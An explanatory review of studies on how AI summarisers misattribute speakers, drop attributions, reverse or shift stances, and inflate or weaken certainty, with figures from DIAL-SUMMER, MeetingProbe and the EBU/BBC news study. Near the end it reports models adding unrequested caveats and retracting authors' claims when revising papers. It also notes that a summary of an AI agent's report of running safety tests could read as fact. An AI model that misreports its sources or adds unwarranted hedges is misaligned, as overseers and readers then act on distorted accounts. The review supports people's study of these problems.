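*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a summariser turns "I" and "you" into a third-person account. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B summarise 192 written conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each 4 to 20 turns long. Two trained annotators checked each summary for each type of error, and the researchers settled disagreements.

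The scheme sorts errors into two levels. At the dialogue level, a summary can put turns in the wrong order, miss a turn, confuse the speakers, assume something about a speaker's identity, such as gender, or present what someone said as fact (viewpoint distortion). Within a turn, a summary can link the wrong items, change the meaning, invent something the speaker never said, add an outside explanation, or leave out a detail.

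Ramnath and colleagues define viewpoint distortion strictly. In one illustration, the assistant says that it is looking up a steak recipe, and a summary states that the assistant began looking one up. They count this as an error because the conversation shows only that the assistant said so. The distinction seems more important when an AI agent says that it has run the safety tests and a summary reports that it ran them.

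By this standard, 20.8% of the summaries contained viewpoint distortion. It tended to appear at the start of the summary, often because the user had opened by explaining why they wanted something and the summary repeated the explanation as fact. Ramnath and colleagues report that most hallucination types, including speaker misattribution and changed meaning, each appeared in roughly 15% to 30% of summaries. Misattribution affected at most 24%, the share of summaries with any dialogue-level hallucination. Misattribution and changed meaning appeared mainly in the middle of the summary, while invented remarks and added explanations appeared mainly at the end. Overall, 70.3% of the summaries had at least one hallucination, not counting viewpoint distortion.

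These rates are high partly because the annotation was strict. "Changed meaning" covers exaggeration and questions rewritten as statements as well as outright reversals, so it doesn't measure how often a position was reversed. The summariser is also an older open model, released by Meta in December 2024, and current systems probably make fewer of these errors. But the conversations had only two parties, labelled "Human" and "Assistant", which made attribution easier than in a meeting, where a summariser has many more names to confuse. The prompt also asked for a faithful summary in the active voice, with the user and the assistant as its subjects, which should have discouraged viewpoint distortion.

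The researchers then gave four LLM judges a definition and a few examples each, and asked them to find the errors. The figures below are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty summaries a judge flagged and the share of sound ones it passed. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint distortion | 78.0% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 57.4% |
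| Speaker misattribution | 70.8% | 72.9% | 69.7% | 58.7% |
| Changed meaning | 55.0% | 51.6% | 51.9% | 47.8% |

Only GPT-5 was much good at finding viewpoint distortion. The other judges did better on single sentences, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reaching 76%, probably because the researchers counted a whole summary as faulty if the judge flagged any sentence in it, so a few false alarms spoiled the results for whole summaries. None of the judges did much better than chance on changed meaning. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models tolerate more rewording than the annotators did, in which case some of the disagreement is about how much rewording counts as a change in meaning. Judges can also be too strict, as in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), where the agents had only reported a teammate's mistake.

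### Is dropping "she said" harmless?

Many people would not call viewpoint distortion an error. Readers of meeting minutes know that the contents are things people said there, and repeating "she said" in every sentence makes a summary longer and duller. Ramnath and colleagues acknowledge that Gao and Wan's 2022 evaluation of dialogue summaries did not treat it as a mistake. They themselves call the error subjective and accept it when little is at stake, but they consider it a problem in cases such as a conversation between a client and a bank's customer agent.

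The defence is strongest where saying something makes it so. When Ortiz, as chair, announces that the group will meet again after the audit, that settles it, so "The group will meet again after the audit" loses almost nothing by omitting the attribution. But "The failure rate is around 2 per cent" is Evans's estimate of a fact about the system, and Evans could be wrong. The convention that everything in the minutes is only what somebody said doesn't help much here, because the summary names Bell, Chen and Dahl when it gives their views, and a reader could reasonably conclude that the one unattributed figure is an established result. The convention helps even less once someone copies the sentence into a board paper, where nothing shows that it came from a conversation.

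Leaving out who made a claim could change a decision. Suppose a customer tells a bank's agent that she did not authorise a £4,000 payment, and a supervisor decides whether to refund it after reading a summary of the call. If the summary reads "The customer did not authorise the payment", it sounds like the outcome of an investigation, and the supervisor may well refund the money. If it reads "The customer says she did not authorise the payment", the supervisor can see that this is the customer's claim and has a reason to ask for the login records first.

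## Misattribution: words credited to the wrong speaker or source

In the bank example, the summary left out who made the claim. A summary can also name the wrong person. That can be harder to notice, because a sentence such as "Dahl won't approve the release without an audit" looks properly sourced. If Chen was the one who objected, an overseer who wants to settle the objection will go to Dahl instead.

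Misattribution can take four forms, shown here with the invented meeting about the 1 March release:

| Error | In the transcript | In a faulty summary |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | Chen won't approve the release without an outside audit. | Dahl won't approve the release without an outside audit. |
| Wrong organisation or publication | Haddad in the privacy team thinks the logging is inadequate. | The outside auditors think the logging is inadequate. |
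| One person's view credited to the group | Evans says the failure rate might be around 2 per cent. | The group put the failure rate at around 2 per cent. |
| Altered or invented quotation | Dahl: "I wouldn't call a limited trial unreasonable." | Dahl: "A limited trial is reasonable." |

A 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, examined how AI assistants answer questions about the news. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts the assistants' errors by type. ChatGPT credited Ukraine's President Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", but his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, said it. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis linking climate change to forest fires, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London.

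The toolkit distinguishes invented quotations from altered ones. Perplexity altered a statement by Sharon Graham, leader of the British trade union Unite, changing "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and "mitigation" to "compensation". These changes might be barely acceptable in a paraphrase, although compensation is a narrower demand than mitigation, but they are wrong inside quotation marks because readers will assume the words are hers.

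### When the link is right and the name is wrong

Researchers also use "attribution" to mean linking each sentence of an AI-written text to the passage that supports it. An assistant can do this well and still name the wrong person, as ChatGPT did in its answer about the minerals deal, which linked to an article that correctly named Svyrydenko.

An AI answer can also credit a source that its links don't lead to. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes an answer about the Los Angeles fires in which Gemini repeatedly cited the Canadian broadcaster CBC News. None of the answer's five links led to CBC, and CBC's own journalists couldn't find where the statements came from, apart from interviews with experts. Overseers will find this kind of mistake only if they open the links.

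### Speaker labels in the transcript

Some misattributions arise during transcription, before a language model summarises anything. To transcribe a meeting, software turns the sound into text and cuts it into segments, often at pauses. It then compares the voice in each segment with a short sample from every participant and uses the name of the closest match. If that name is wrong, even an accurate summary of the transcript will credit the wrong person. Wrong names do the most damage to sentences with "I" in them, because a sentence like "I won't approve the release" contains no other clue to who is refusing.

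He, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback*, tested a live transcription system on about nine hours of recordings from 16 meetings, each with three or four speakers. The system put the wrong name on 22% of the speech, not counting moments when people talked over each other. Much of the error came from segments that mixed several voices. Even if the system had assigned every segment to the best possible speaker, 9.5% of the speech would still have had the wrong name. In one case the system merged four turns by three people and credited everything to the one who had only said "Yeah".

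The 22% is probably higher than typical. The system's combined error rate, which also counts missed speech and noise mistaken for speech, was 36%, compared with the 20% to 30% that He and colleagues cite for other recent live systems. Software that can wait for the whole recording also has more information to use.

Their remedy relies on participants to correct speaker labels. After every ten segments, a language model shows them a short summary of who said what. Someone who spots a mistake can say, for example, that Rosa, not Sara, mentioned overfitting. Another model then finds the passage, changes its label and saves the audio as a new sample of Rosa's voice. A separate program splits any segment in which fewer than 70% of the words seem to come from one speaker.

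Splitting the segments cut the share of speech credited to the wrong speaker from 22% to 17%, and the complete system cut it to 10%. The participants' corrections helped mainly by giving the software new samples of their voices. Without those samples, the error with both splitting and corrections was nearly 18%, no better than with splitting alone.

In this test, GPT-4o made the corrections in place of real participants, with access to the true transcript. When the researchers checked its corrections on eight other meetings, 79% were right. Real participants know their own words better than GPT-4o does, but they may not notice a mistake while they are talking. In a small trial with three of the paper's authors, making corrections took about 8% of the meeting time.

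A correction can also create a new misattribution. In one recorded meeting, a participant asked whether embossing a logo would cost money. The software merged the question with the turns that followed, including another person's "that's a good idea", and attributed all of it to a third person. An early version of the correction tool reassigned the whole segment to the participant who had asked the question, which wrongly credited them with the approving remark too. The final version reassigned only the question.

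### Pronouns and interruptions

Even when every speaker label is correct, a summariser has to work out who "she", "we" and "they" are. In line 4 of the invented meeting, Dahl reports that Haddad said "she thinks the logging is inadequate". A model that took "she" to mean Chen, the previous speaker, would credit the head of security with an objection that came from the privacy team. The news summariser built by Gangi Reddy and colleagues identified speakers much less reliably without a step for linking names and pronouns to people.

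The word "we" can also lead to misattribution. If Bell said "We're happy with the date", "we" could mean the operations team or everyone at the table. If the summary reads "The group is happy with the date", an overseer might think that security and legal had agreed, even if Bell meant only the operations team.

Interruptions can separate a statement from its condition. Suppose Chen says "I won't approve the release", Bell breaks in with "We've already told the customers", and Chen finishes with "unless the auditors sign off first". Because the condition follows Bell's remark, a summariser might attribute it to Bell or drop it as a fragment.

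The evidence that interruptions cause errors is indirect. Khairy and colleagues, whose study of meeting assistants appears below, found more failures in informal meetings with quick changes of topic than in parliamentary sessions, where people take turns. But the two settings also differed in subject, formality and number of speakers, so interruptions may not have caused the extra failures.

### Merging turns to save space

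A summariser saves a lot of space by combining turns. In the invented meeting, Chen demands an audit, Dahl passes on a worry about the logging, and Evans warns that the team has run only short tests. A compressed version might read "Chen, Dahl and Evans want an audit before the release". All three gave reasons for caution, but only Chen asked for an audit. An overseer reading this would think that three departments supported the audit.

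Merging claims from different sources can also obscure a disagreement between them. When the Swedish broadcaster SVT asked Perplexity why Ukraine can't join NATO, the answer combined claims from the two sides of the war without making clear which side made each claim. A summary of an AI agent's log could make the same kind of error and present a bystander's comment as an approval. Ramnath and colleagues found misattribution even in summaries of conversations between one person and one assistant.

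Crediting the group is sometimes correct. When Ortiz, as chair, announces "we decide nothing today", a summary can fairly report that the group decided nothing. The summariser makes an error when it infers agreement because nobody objected or because the last speaker sounded confident.

### MeetingProbe

Khairy and colleagues at Microsoft tested how well AI assistants answer questions about meetings and published the results in August 2026 as a collection called MeetingProbe. They used 20 transcripts: six from product-design meetings with four speakers each, six from research meetings with four to eight speakers, and eight from parliamentary sessions with seven to 105 speakers. The assistants worked from finished transcripts, so the results don't include speech-recognition errors.

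The researchers built a system that looks for hard questions and learns from its results, instead of writing a fixed list. One model, the planner, chooses which kind of reasoning to test next, such as remembering who said something or putting events in order, without access to the transcript. A second model reads the transcript and writes a question of that kind that a participant might plausibly ask. After the system checks that the question can be answered from the transcript, the assistant responds and a judge scores the answer. The system repeats this for up to 20 rounds of ten questions per transcript.

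To choose between kinds of reasoning, the planner sees a score for each kind d:

score(d) = r(d) + √(ln N / k(d))

Here r(d) is the share of earlier questions of kind d that exposed a failure, with half credit for near misses. N is the number of questions asked so far, and k(d) is the number of those of kind d. The square root is larger for kinds that have rarely been tried, which makes the system more likely to try them. The formula mattered less than the planner. On five of the transcripts, removing the scores lowered the failure rate only from 7.1% to 6.2%, a difference that could be chance. Replacing the planner with random choices lowered it to 2.9%.

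MeetingProbe's failure rates are therefore well above what random questions would produce. Even the 2.9% isn't an estimate of the failure rate in everyday use, because the system still wrote each random question to test a particular kind of reasoning.

The judge is GPT-5.2 with detailed scoring instructions. It receives only the transcript, the question and the answer, and it scores the answer's faithfulness and completeness separately from 1 to 5. An answer fails if either score is 3 or less, so it can fail for leaving something out even if everything in it is true.

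Khairy and colleagues adjusted these instructions on 150 answers from six meetings, then tested the judge on 90 answers from six others. Three judges based on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from a different developer, set the expected scores, which the researchers compared with the transcripts. By that standard, 85% of the answers the judge flagged were failures, and it caught 81% of all failures. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 planted one error in each of 239 good answers. The judge caught 93 of 95 swapped speakers and 55 of 58 reversed claims, but only 44 of 56 changed numbers.

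The results on planted errors are encouraging for misattribution, although errors that a model inserts on purpose are probably easier to spot than natural ones. The 85% figure needs more caution because failures were common in the test, where a third of the 90 answers were deliberately damaged and another third deliberately thin. Failures are rare among a good assistant's answers, so false alarms make up a larger share of what the judge flags. If the judge wrongly flagged just 2% of sound answers, those false alarms would account for over a third of the failures reported for the best model.

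That model, GPT-5.2-chat, failed on 5.2% of questions. GPT-4.1 failed on 10.1% and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3%. The search ran separately against each model, so they didn't all face the same questions. A language model then sorted the 1,049 failures into eight types:

| Type of failure | All three models | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident paraphrase of vague words | 27.3% | 29.4% | 24.6% | 28.3% |
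| Unsupported counts or "complete" lists | 16.9% | 20.3% | 21.5% | 12.6% |
| Speaker misattribution | 16.0% | 10.7% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| Tentative discussion reported as a decision | 13.4% | 8.5% | 17.5% | 12.4% |
| Invented or over-specific action items | 10.4% | 15.8% | 8.3% | 9.9% |
| Wrong order of events | 8.6% | 8.5% | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| Wrong reason for someone's position | 4.0% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
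| Wrong set or number of participants | 3.3% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 3.8% |

These are shares of failures, not of all answers. Multiplying them by the failure rates suggests that GPT-5.2-chat named the wrong speaker in roughly 0.6% of its answers, GPT-4.1 in 1.4% and GPT-4.1-mini in 3%. Misattribution fell faster than failures overall as the models got better.

Other rows in the table involve misattribution in a broader sense. An invented action item can credit someone with a commitment they never made. Reporting tentative discussion as a decision credits the group with something it hasn't agreed to. Together with speaker misattribution and wrong lists of participants, these two types make up 43% of failures, although in some of the action items only the deadline was invented. For an overseer, a false decision may well be worse than a wrong name, because it makes an open question look settled.

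Parliamentary sessions produced fewer failures than other meetings. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 3.4% of questions about them, compared with 5.8% for research meetings and 7.0% for product design. But 41% of its parliamentary failures were severe (a score of 1 or 2), compared with 23% for research meetings and 22% for product design. Severe failures therefore affected about 1.4% of parliamentary questions, close to the rate for the other two groups. Formal turn-taking seems to have reduced this model's minor errors but not its severe ones. The weaker models, however, made fewer severe errors on parliamentary sessions than on product-design meetings.

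Answering a question is also a different task from writing a summary. An assistant asked "Who first objected to the price?" has to give a name, whereas a summariser can leave it out. But a summary makes many claims, and any of them can be wrong. MeetingProbe is good evidence that models confuse speakers even when the labels are correct, but its percentages don't measure how often this happens in minutes.

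### How assistants credit the news

The EBU and BBC study covers a different situation, in which an assistant searches the web and combines several publications into one answer. An official who asks for a briefing on a public controversy would get a similar kind of answer. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", came from real searches. Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

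Journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and value judgements added by the assistant. A problem was "significant" if it could materially affect the answer, for example by misleading the reader. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems, at 20%.

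The 31% includes answers with no links and answers whose links didn't support the claim, as well as answers that credited the wrong organisation, so it isn't a rate of misattribution alone. Gemini also raised the figure, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 18% for the other three assistants combined.

In 54% of its answers, Gemini used phrases such as "according to RTVE", the Spanish broadcaster, but linked to another organisation or to nothing, which is misattribution or close to it. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini named the broadcaster because it was asked for the broadcaster's material. If so, telling an assistant to attribute every claim could produce more false attributions as well as more true ones.

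Quotations were more reliable than sourcing but still needed checking. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them, from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. In one invented quotation, Gemini reported that Orbán "is described as" Putin's bridgehead in the EU, but ZDF's journalists couldn't find the phrase in the article Gemini cited.

In 6% of answers, the assistant caused significant problems by presenting opinions as fact or crediting them to the wrong party. Gemini counted SVT among Orbán's critics, although the criticism was not SVT's own. This error is serious because SVT is a broadcaster with a duty to be impartial. A regulator that relied on a similar summary of consultation responses might record a neutral body as an opponent.

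These ratings depend partly on who gave them. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and the EBU and BBC accept that differences in strictness probably explain some of the gap. The journalists also worked for organisations with an interest in how assistants use their reporting. But project teams rechecked every significant problem against the evidence, which should have removed some false alarms.

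An earlier BBC study used responses from December 2024, which allows a rough comparison over time. The share of BBC-rated answers with a significant problem fell from 51% (of 362 answers) to 37% (of 237). Failures to separate opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. Gemini's sourcing hardly changed, with significant sourcing problems in 47% of its answers in the second round.

A drop of 14 points is too large to be due to chance alone, but the two tests differed. The first used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, which would if anything make the improvement look smaller. The second test's questions also had to be set further ahead, so it probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants. The result suggests real progress over six months but doesn't show how much. In the EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind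 shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the broadcasters said they wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. Companies have since updated their assistants, so the rates describe products from mid-2025.

The quotation figures from the two rounds measure different things, so they don't show a trend. Nieman Lab reported that in the first study, 13% of quotations from BBC articles were altered or missing from the article cited. The 12% in the second study is a share of answers, and it covers only significant problems.

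Some of these errors misstated an organisation's position as well as misusing its name. Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* reports that, in the first study, a Gemini response included the claim that Britain's National Health Service recommends methods other than vaping to smokers who want to quit. The service does recommend vaping. In the second study, ChatGPT cited the Swiss broadcaster SRF for the claim that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, but the SRF article reported that the EU was reluctant to criticise Hungary.

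## Changes of stance: reversal, lost conditions and added certainty

ChatGPT's answer about Hungary named the right institution but misreported its position. The size of such a change is |t − s|, where s is the value of the position in the source and t is its value in the summary. The value is +1 if someone supports a proposal or presents a claim as true, −1 if they oppose the proposal or present the claim as false, and 0 if they are undecided or make their answer depend on a condition.

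| | Summary: for (+1) | Summary: undecided or conditional (0) | Summary: against (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source: for (+1)** | preserved | partial shift | full reversal |
| **Source: undecided or conditional (0)** | partial shift | preserved | partial shift |
| **Source: against (−1)** | full reversal | partial shift | preserved |

Strictly, a stance reversal is a change of 2, which occurs in only two of the nine cells. The other four errors are partial shifts, in which the summary reports an undecided speaker as firm or a firm speaker as undecided. The source value has to be the speaker's position at the end of the record, after any conditions and changes of mind.

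Four positions from the invented meeting fit the table as follows:

| Position | In the transcript | In the summary | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen on the release | no approval unless the auditors sign off (0) | approval once the auditors sign off (0) | none on this scale |
| Bell on 1 March | support withdrawn (0) | for (+1) | partial shift |
| Evans on a 2 per cent failure rate | might be right, only short tests run (0) | stated as fact (+1) | partial shift |
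| Dahl on a limited trial | wouldn't call it unreasonable (0, or weakly +1) | called it unreasonable (−1) | partial shift or full reversal |

The summary got all four wrong, but only Dahl's could count as a full reversal, and only if the double negative expressed approval. Chen's case shows how coarse the scale is, since a refusal with an exception and a promise with a condition both score 0. The scale also doesn't measure consequences. Shortening Chen's sentence to "Chen won't approve the release" or "Chen will approve the release" is a shift of 1 either way, but the first might delay a release and the second might let one go ahead without an audit.

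### Reversal without a false sentence

Suppose Bell had said in line 7, "I am now against 1 March". A summary that reported only that Bell spoke in support of the date would still match line 2, but a director who read it would wrongly think Bell still supported the date.

Leaving out a condition can have the same effect. Imagine that a charity writes to a parliamentary committee: "We oppose the bill as drafted. If the committee removes clause 4, we will support it." An official's summary accurately records that the charity opposes the bill as drafted. The committee then removes clause 4, so the charity now supports the bill, but the official has only the summary and still counts the charity as an opponent.

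Both summaries are faithful, so a checker who compared them with the source sentence by sentence would find nothing wrong. The checker has to work out each speaker's final position from the whole record, then compare it with the position a reader would infer from the summary.

### Tests for a flipped conclusion

Medical researchers were testing for reversed conclusions before the current generation of models. *MS2* (2021), by DeYoung and colleagues, introduced a collection of about 20,000 literature reviews for training and testing systems that summarise medical studies. For a sample of reviews, the researchers labelled whether the main finding in the system's summary and in the original summary was that the treatment increased an outcome, decreased it or made no difference, or that there was not enough evidence. The two summaries had the same label in 67 of 133 cases.

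That is a poor result, but the other 66 were not all reversals, because a mismatch between "increases" and "insufficient evidence" also counted. The task was also harder than summarising one document, because the studies behind a review often had conflicting results. A later competition ranked systems partly by an automatic score based on the direction of effects. *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (2023) found that automatic scores were a poor substitute for human judgement.

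Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, measured framing change, meaning a change in a text's overall tone. Four models summarised 1,000 broadcast interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed in 21.86% of cases. The researchers also published every type of change, so the results can be sorted in the same way as the stance table. These are averages over the four models:

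| Change in tone | Interviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive to negative, or negative to positive | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Positive or negative to neutral | 13.0% | 14.7% |
| Neutral to positive or negative | 10.4% | 2.7% |

Full flips therefore make up only about one in fifteen of the changes behind the headline figure. Most of the rest were shifts to or from neutral, where the labels are least certain. In one of the paper's examples, a customer praises a tablet, lists its faults and decides to return it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but the summary had reported the customer's verdict correctly. Tone also differs from stance, because someone can support a proposal in gloomy language. The models were small and are now old, so the pattern is more informative than the rates.

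A more recent study used a stance table with five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, gave a model a proposition and a position and asked it to write a short argument. The same model, with no memory of the first step, then read the argument and identified the position. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each position on 112 debate topics. They calculated a preservation rate, which is the average probability that the second step recovers the original position:

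preservation rate = (T₁₁ + T₂₂ + T₃₃ + T₄₄ + T₅₅) / 5, averaged over topics,

where Tᵢⱼ is the probability that a message starting at position i ends at position j. Random guessing would give 0.2. None of the nine models exceeded 0.7 with the standard prompts, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.593. It preserved "agree strongly" and "disagree strongly" at least 98% of the time, but "agree" only 15% and "disagree" only 14%. These two moderate positions account for about 84% of its errors.

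The most common error across the study was to make a moderate position extreme. The task probably explains part of this, because a model told to argue for "agree" tends to write a one-sided case, which gives no sign that the agreement is only mild. A summariser starts from a person's own words, which may contain such signs. But some positions also switched sides. On the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", GPT-5.4 changed some messages from "agree" to "disagree" or "disagree strongly".

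Full reversals can also occur in simple editing. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked models to revise student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku was supposed to correct only the grammar, though it also had an expert's comments on the draft. It reversed the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", raised the certainty by deleting "perhaps", and invented a condition by adding that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. This is one example, and the study gives no rate for such errors.

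### Certainty distortion

A summary can report someone's position correctly but make them sound more or less certain than they were. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this certainty distortion. In one example, a radiology report listed lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on a chest X-ray. Qwen3-8B's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause, which could lead a doctor to start treating it.

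The researchers define the change as δ = c(rewrite) − c(source), where c is how certain a text sounds on a scale from 0 to 1. They ask GPT-5.4-mini which of the two texts sounds more certain, without identifying the original, rather than measuring c directly. The model chooses one of five answers, from "clearly A" to "clearly B", then repeats the comparison with the texts in the opposite order. If the two answers favor different texts, the pair counts as a tie. The distortion rate is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero.

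To test this judge, 129 people compared 240 pairs. They often disagreed with one another, but the judge matched the average human view better than a typical participant did (a correlation of 0.47 versus 0.34). The judge is therefore reasonable for comparing models, but some of the shifts it records may be unimportant, because a slight difference that many readers would not notice counts as much as a clear one.

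Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The table gives the share of rewrites that changed the certainty:

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as a news report | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, for a patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
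| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On science, Llama raised and lowered it equally often, and GPT-5.4-nano did so roughly equally. On radiology, Llama lowered it more often than it raised it. News style explains part of the high rates in the second column, because phrases such as "scientists have discovered" sound certain. But by the same measure, human-written news reports about these findings changed the certainty in only 23.9% of cases. The comparison is loose, since the journalists were not doing the same task.

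Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output five times. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. With radiology reports, certainty kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. The share of sentences made less certain hardly grew. This matters for any record that models condense repeatedly, such as minutes that become a board paper and then a briefing, although the test used paraphrases rather than successive summaries.

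The larger models tested also distorted certainty, but not all in the same direction. In news rewrites, Claude Opus 4.7 raised certainty in 31.7% of cases and lowered it in 24.0%. GPT-5.4 raised it in 15.1% and lowered it in 31.0%.

The evidence closest to ordinary summaries comes from a smaller extension to whole documents, which combined summarising with paraphrasing and simplifying. In 500 academic abstracts, 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In radiology reports, the rate was 2% to 5%. These figures are provisional because the researchers have not fully validated the matching step.

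The cause is unclear. The researchers asked each model whether it believed the scientific claims and found no meaningful link between its answers and how it changed the claims' certainty. So the mechanism that Zahraei and colleagues studied, in which a summary departs from a document that conflicts with the model's training, probably explains little of the change. Models may be copying the confident style of science news, or the people who rate answers during training may prefer decisive ones.

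### Overgeneralised science summaries

A claim can also become too broad. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they condensed. They looked for three changes:

- A statement about a measured group becomes a statement about a whole category, as when a result for certain patients becomes "the drug is effective".
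- A past-tense result becomes a present-tense one. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives the example of "was effective in this study" becoming "is effective".
- A finding becomes a recommendation.

One abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were already receiving certain other treatments. Llama 3.3-70B's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It left out the doses and the duration, which a doctor would need.

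Across all the models, summaries of abstracts had about twice the odds of containing such a broad conclusion as the abstracts themselves, though the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. For 100 medical articles, the researchers also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for other doctors. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. University press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate, might have drawn broad conclusions more often than these experts did.

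Peters and Chin-Yee then told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies. Overall, this nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The table covers 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a broad conclusion. It shows how many more of the summaries had one:

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
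| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 69 | 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

The researchers suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. The instruction was also vague. It did not mention tense, scope or certainty, so a model could treat "the drug is effective" as an accurate summary. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, an outside commentator suggested more work on the prompts might have improved or clarified the results. Belem and colleagues' results support that view. When they told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty, distortion in news rewrites fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. Only the explicit instruction about certainty brought increases and decreases close to balance.

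The two studies also had different results for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Setting it to zero was associated with far fewer broad conclusions in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but with more certainty distortion in Belem and colleagues' study. An overseer therefore can't rely on a low temperature to solve both problems.

Some broad claims in summaries come from the source. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) point out that scientists write sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which don't specify how many people they apply to. They conclude that models may read these sentences more broadly than the scientists intended. Abstracts can also make stronger claims than the papers they introduce, so a faithful summary of an abstract can overstate the study. *Will AI be overconfident about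 academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model judged the main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion.

### Newer models: bolder in reports, more timid in revisions

Peters and Chin-Yee collected their last summaries in March 2025. Two studies from October 2026 suggest that the problem has since become less uniform. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that read many documents and write a report. For each main conclusion, a model collected the evidence for and against it from the documents the report cited, and a judge then scored the conclusion for overstatement from 1 (none) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant the conclusion was materially stronger than the evidence.

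By that standard, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol overstated 23% to 32% of their conclusions, Claude Opus 5.5 overstated 45% to 54%, and Gemini Deep Research overstated 85% to 93%, depending on the set of questions. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's flags in a sample, so the true rates may be lower. Utrecht University's article recommended Claude for science summaries because it had generalised least in 2025. Claude did worse than the GPT models on this different task, so results on one task may not carry over to another.

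Part of the problem was that the systems opened few of the documents they cited. Luna opened 19% and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, and both relied on search excerpts for the rest. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either measure alone helped much less. Asking a model to be careful can therefore work if the request is specific and the model is given the cautious passages.

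Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, found the opposite tendency. They asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from scientific papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-4o weakened or narrowed 15% of the authors' claims, and GPT-6 Astra 38%. Astra also retracted 7.9% of the claims, while the other models almost never retracted any. When the researchers asked only for polishing, the models added no more unsupported caveats than the authors had. Many of the unsupported caveats returned when the researchers asked for scientific accuracy, even without mentioning reviewers.

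Some of this caution was justified. Two doctoral students compared Astra's changes with the full papers and agreed that 18 were retractions. They judged 13 of these warranted and one unnecessary. But a summary, unlike a revision, has to keep even an exaggerated claim as the author made it.

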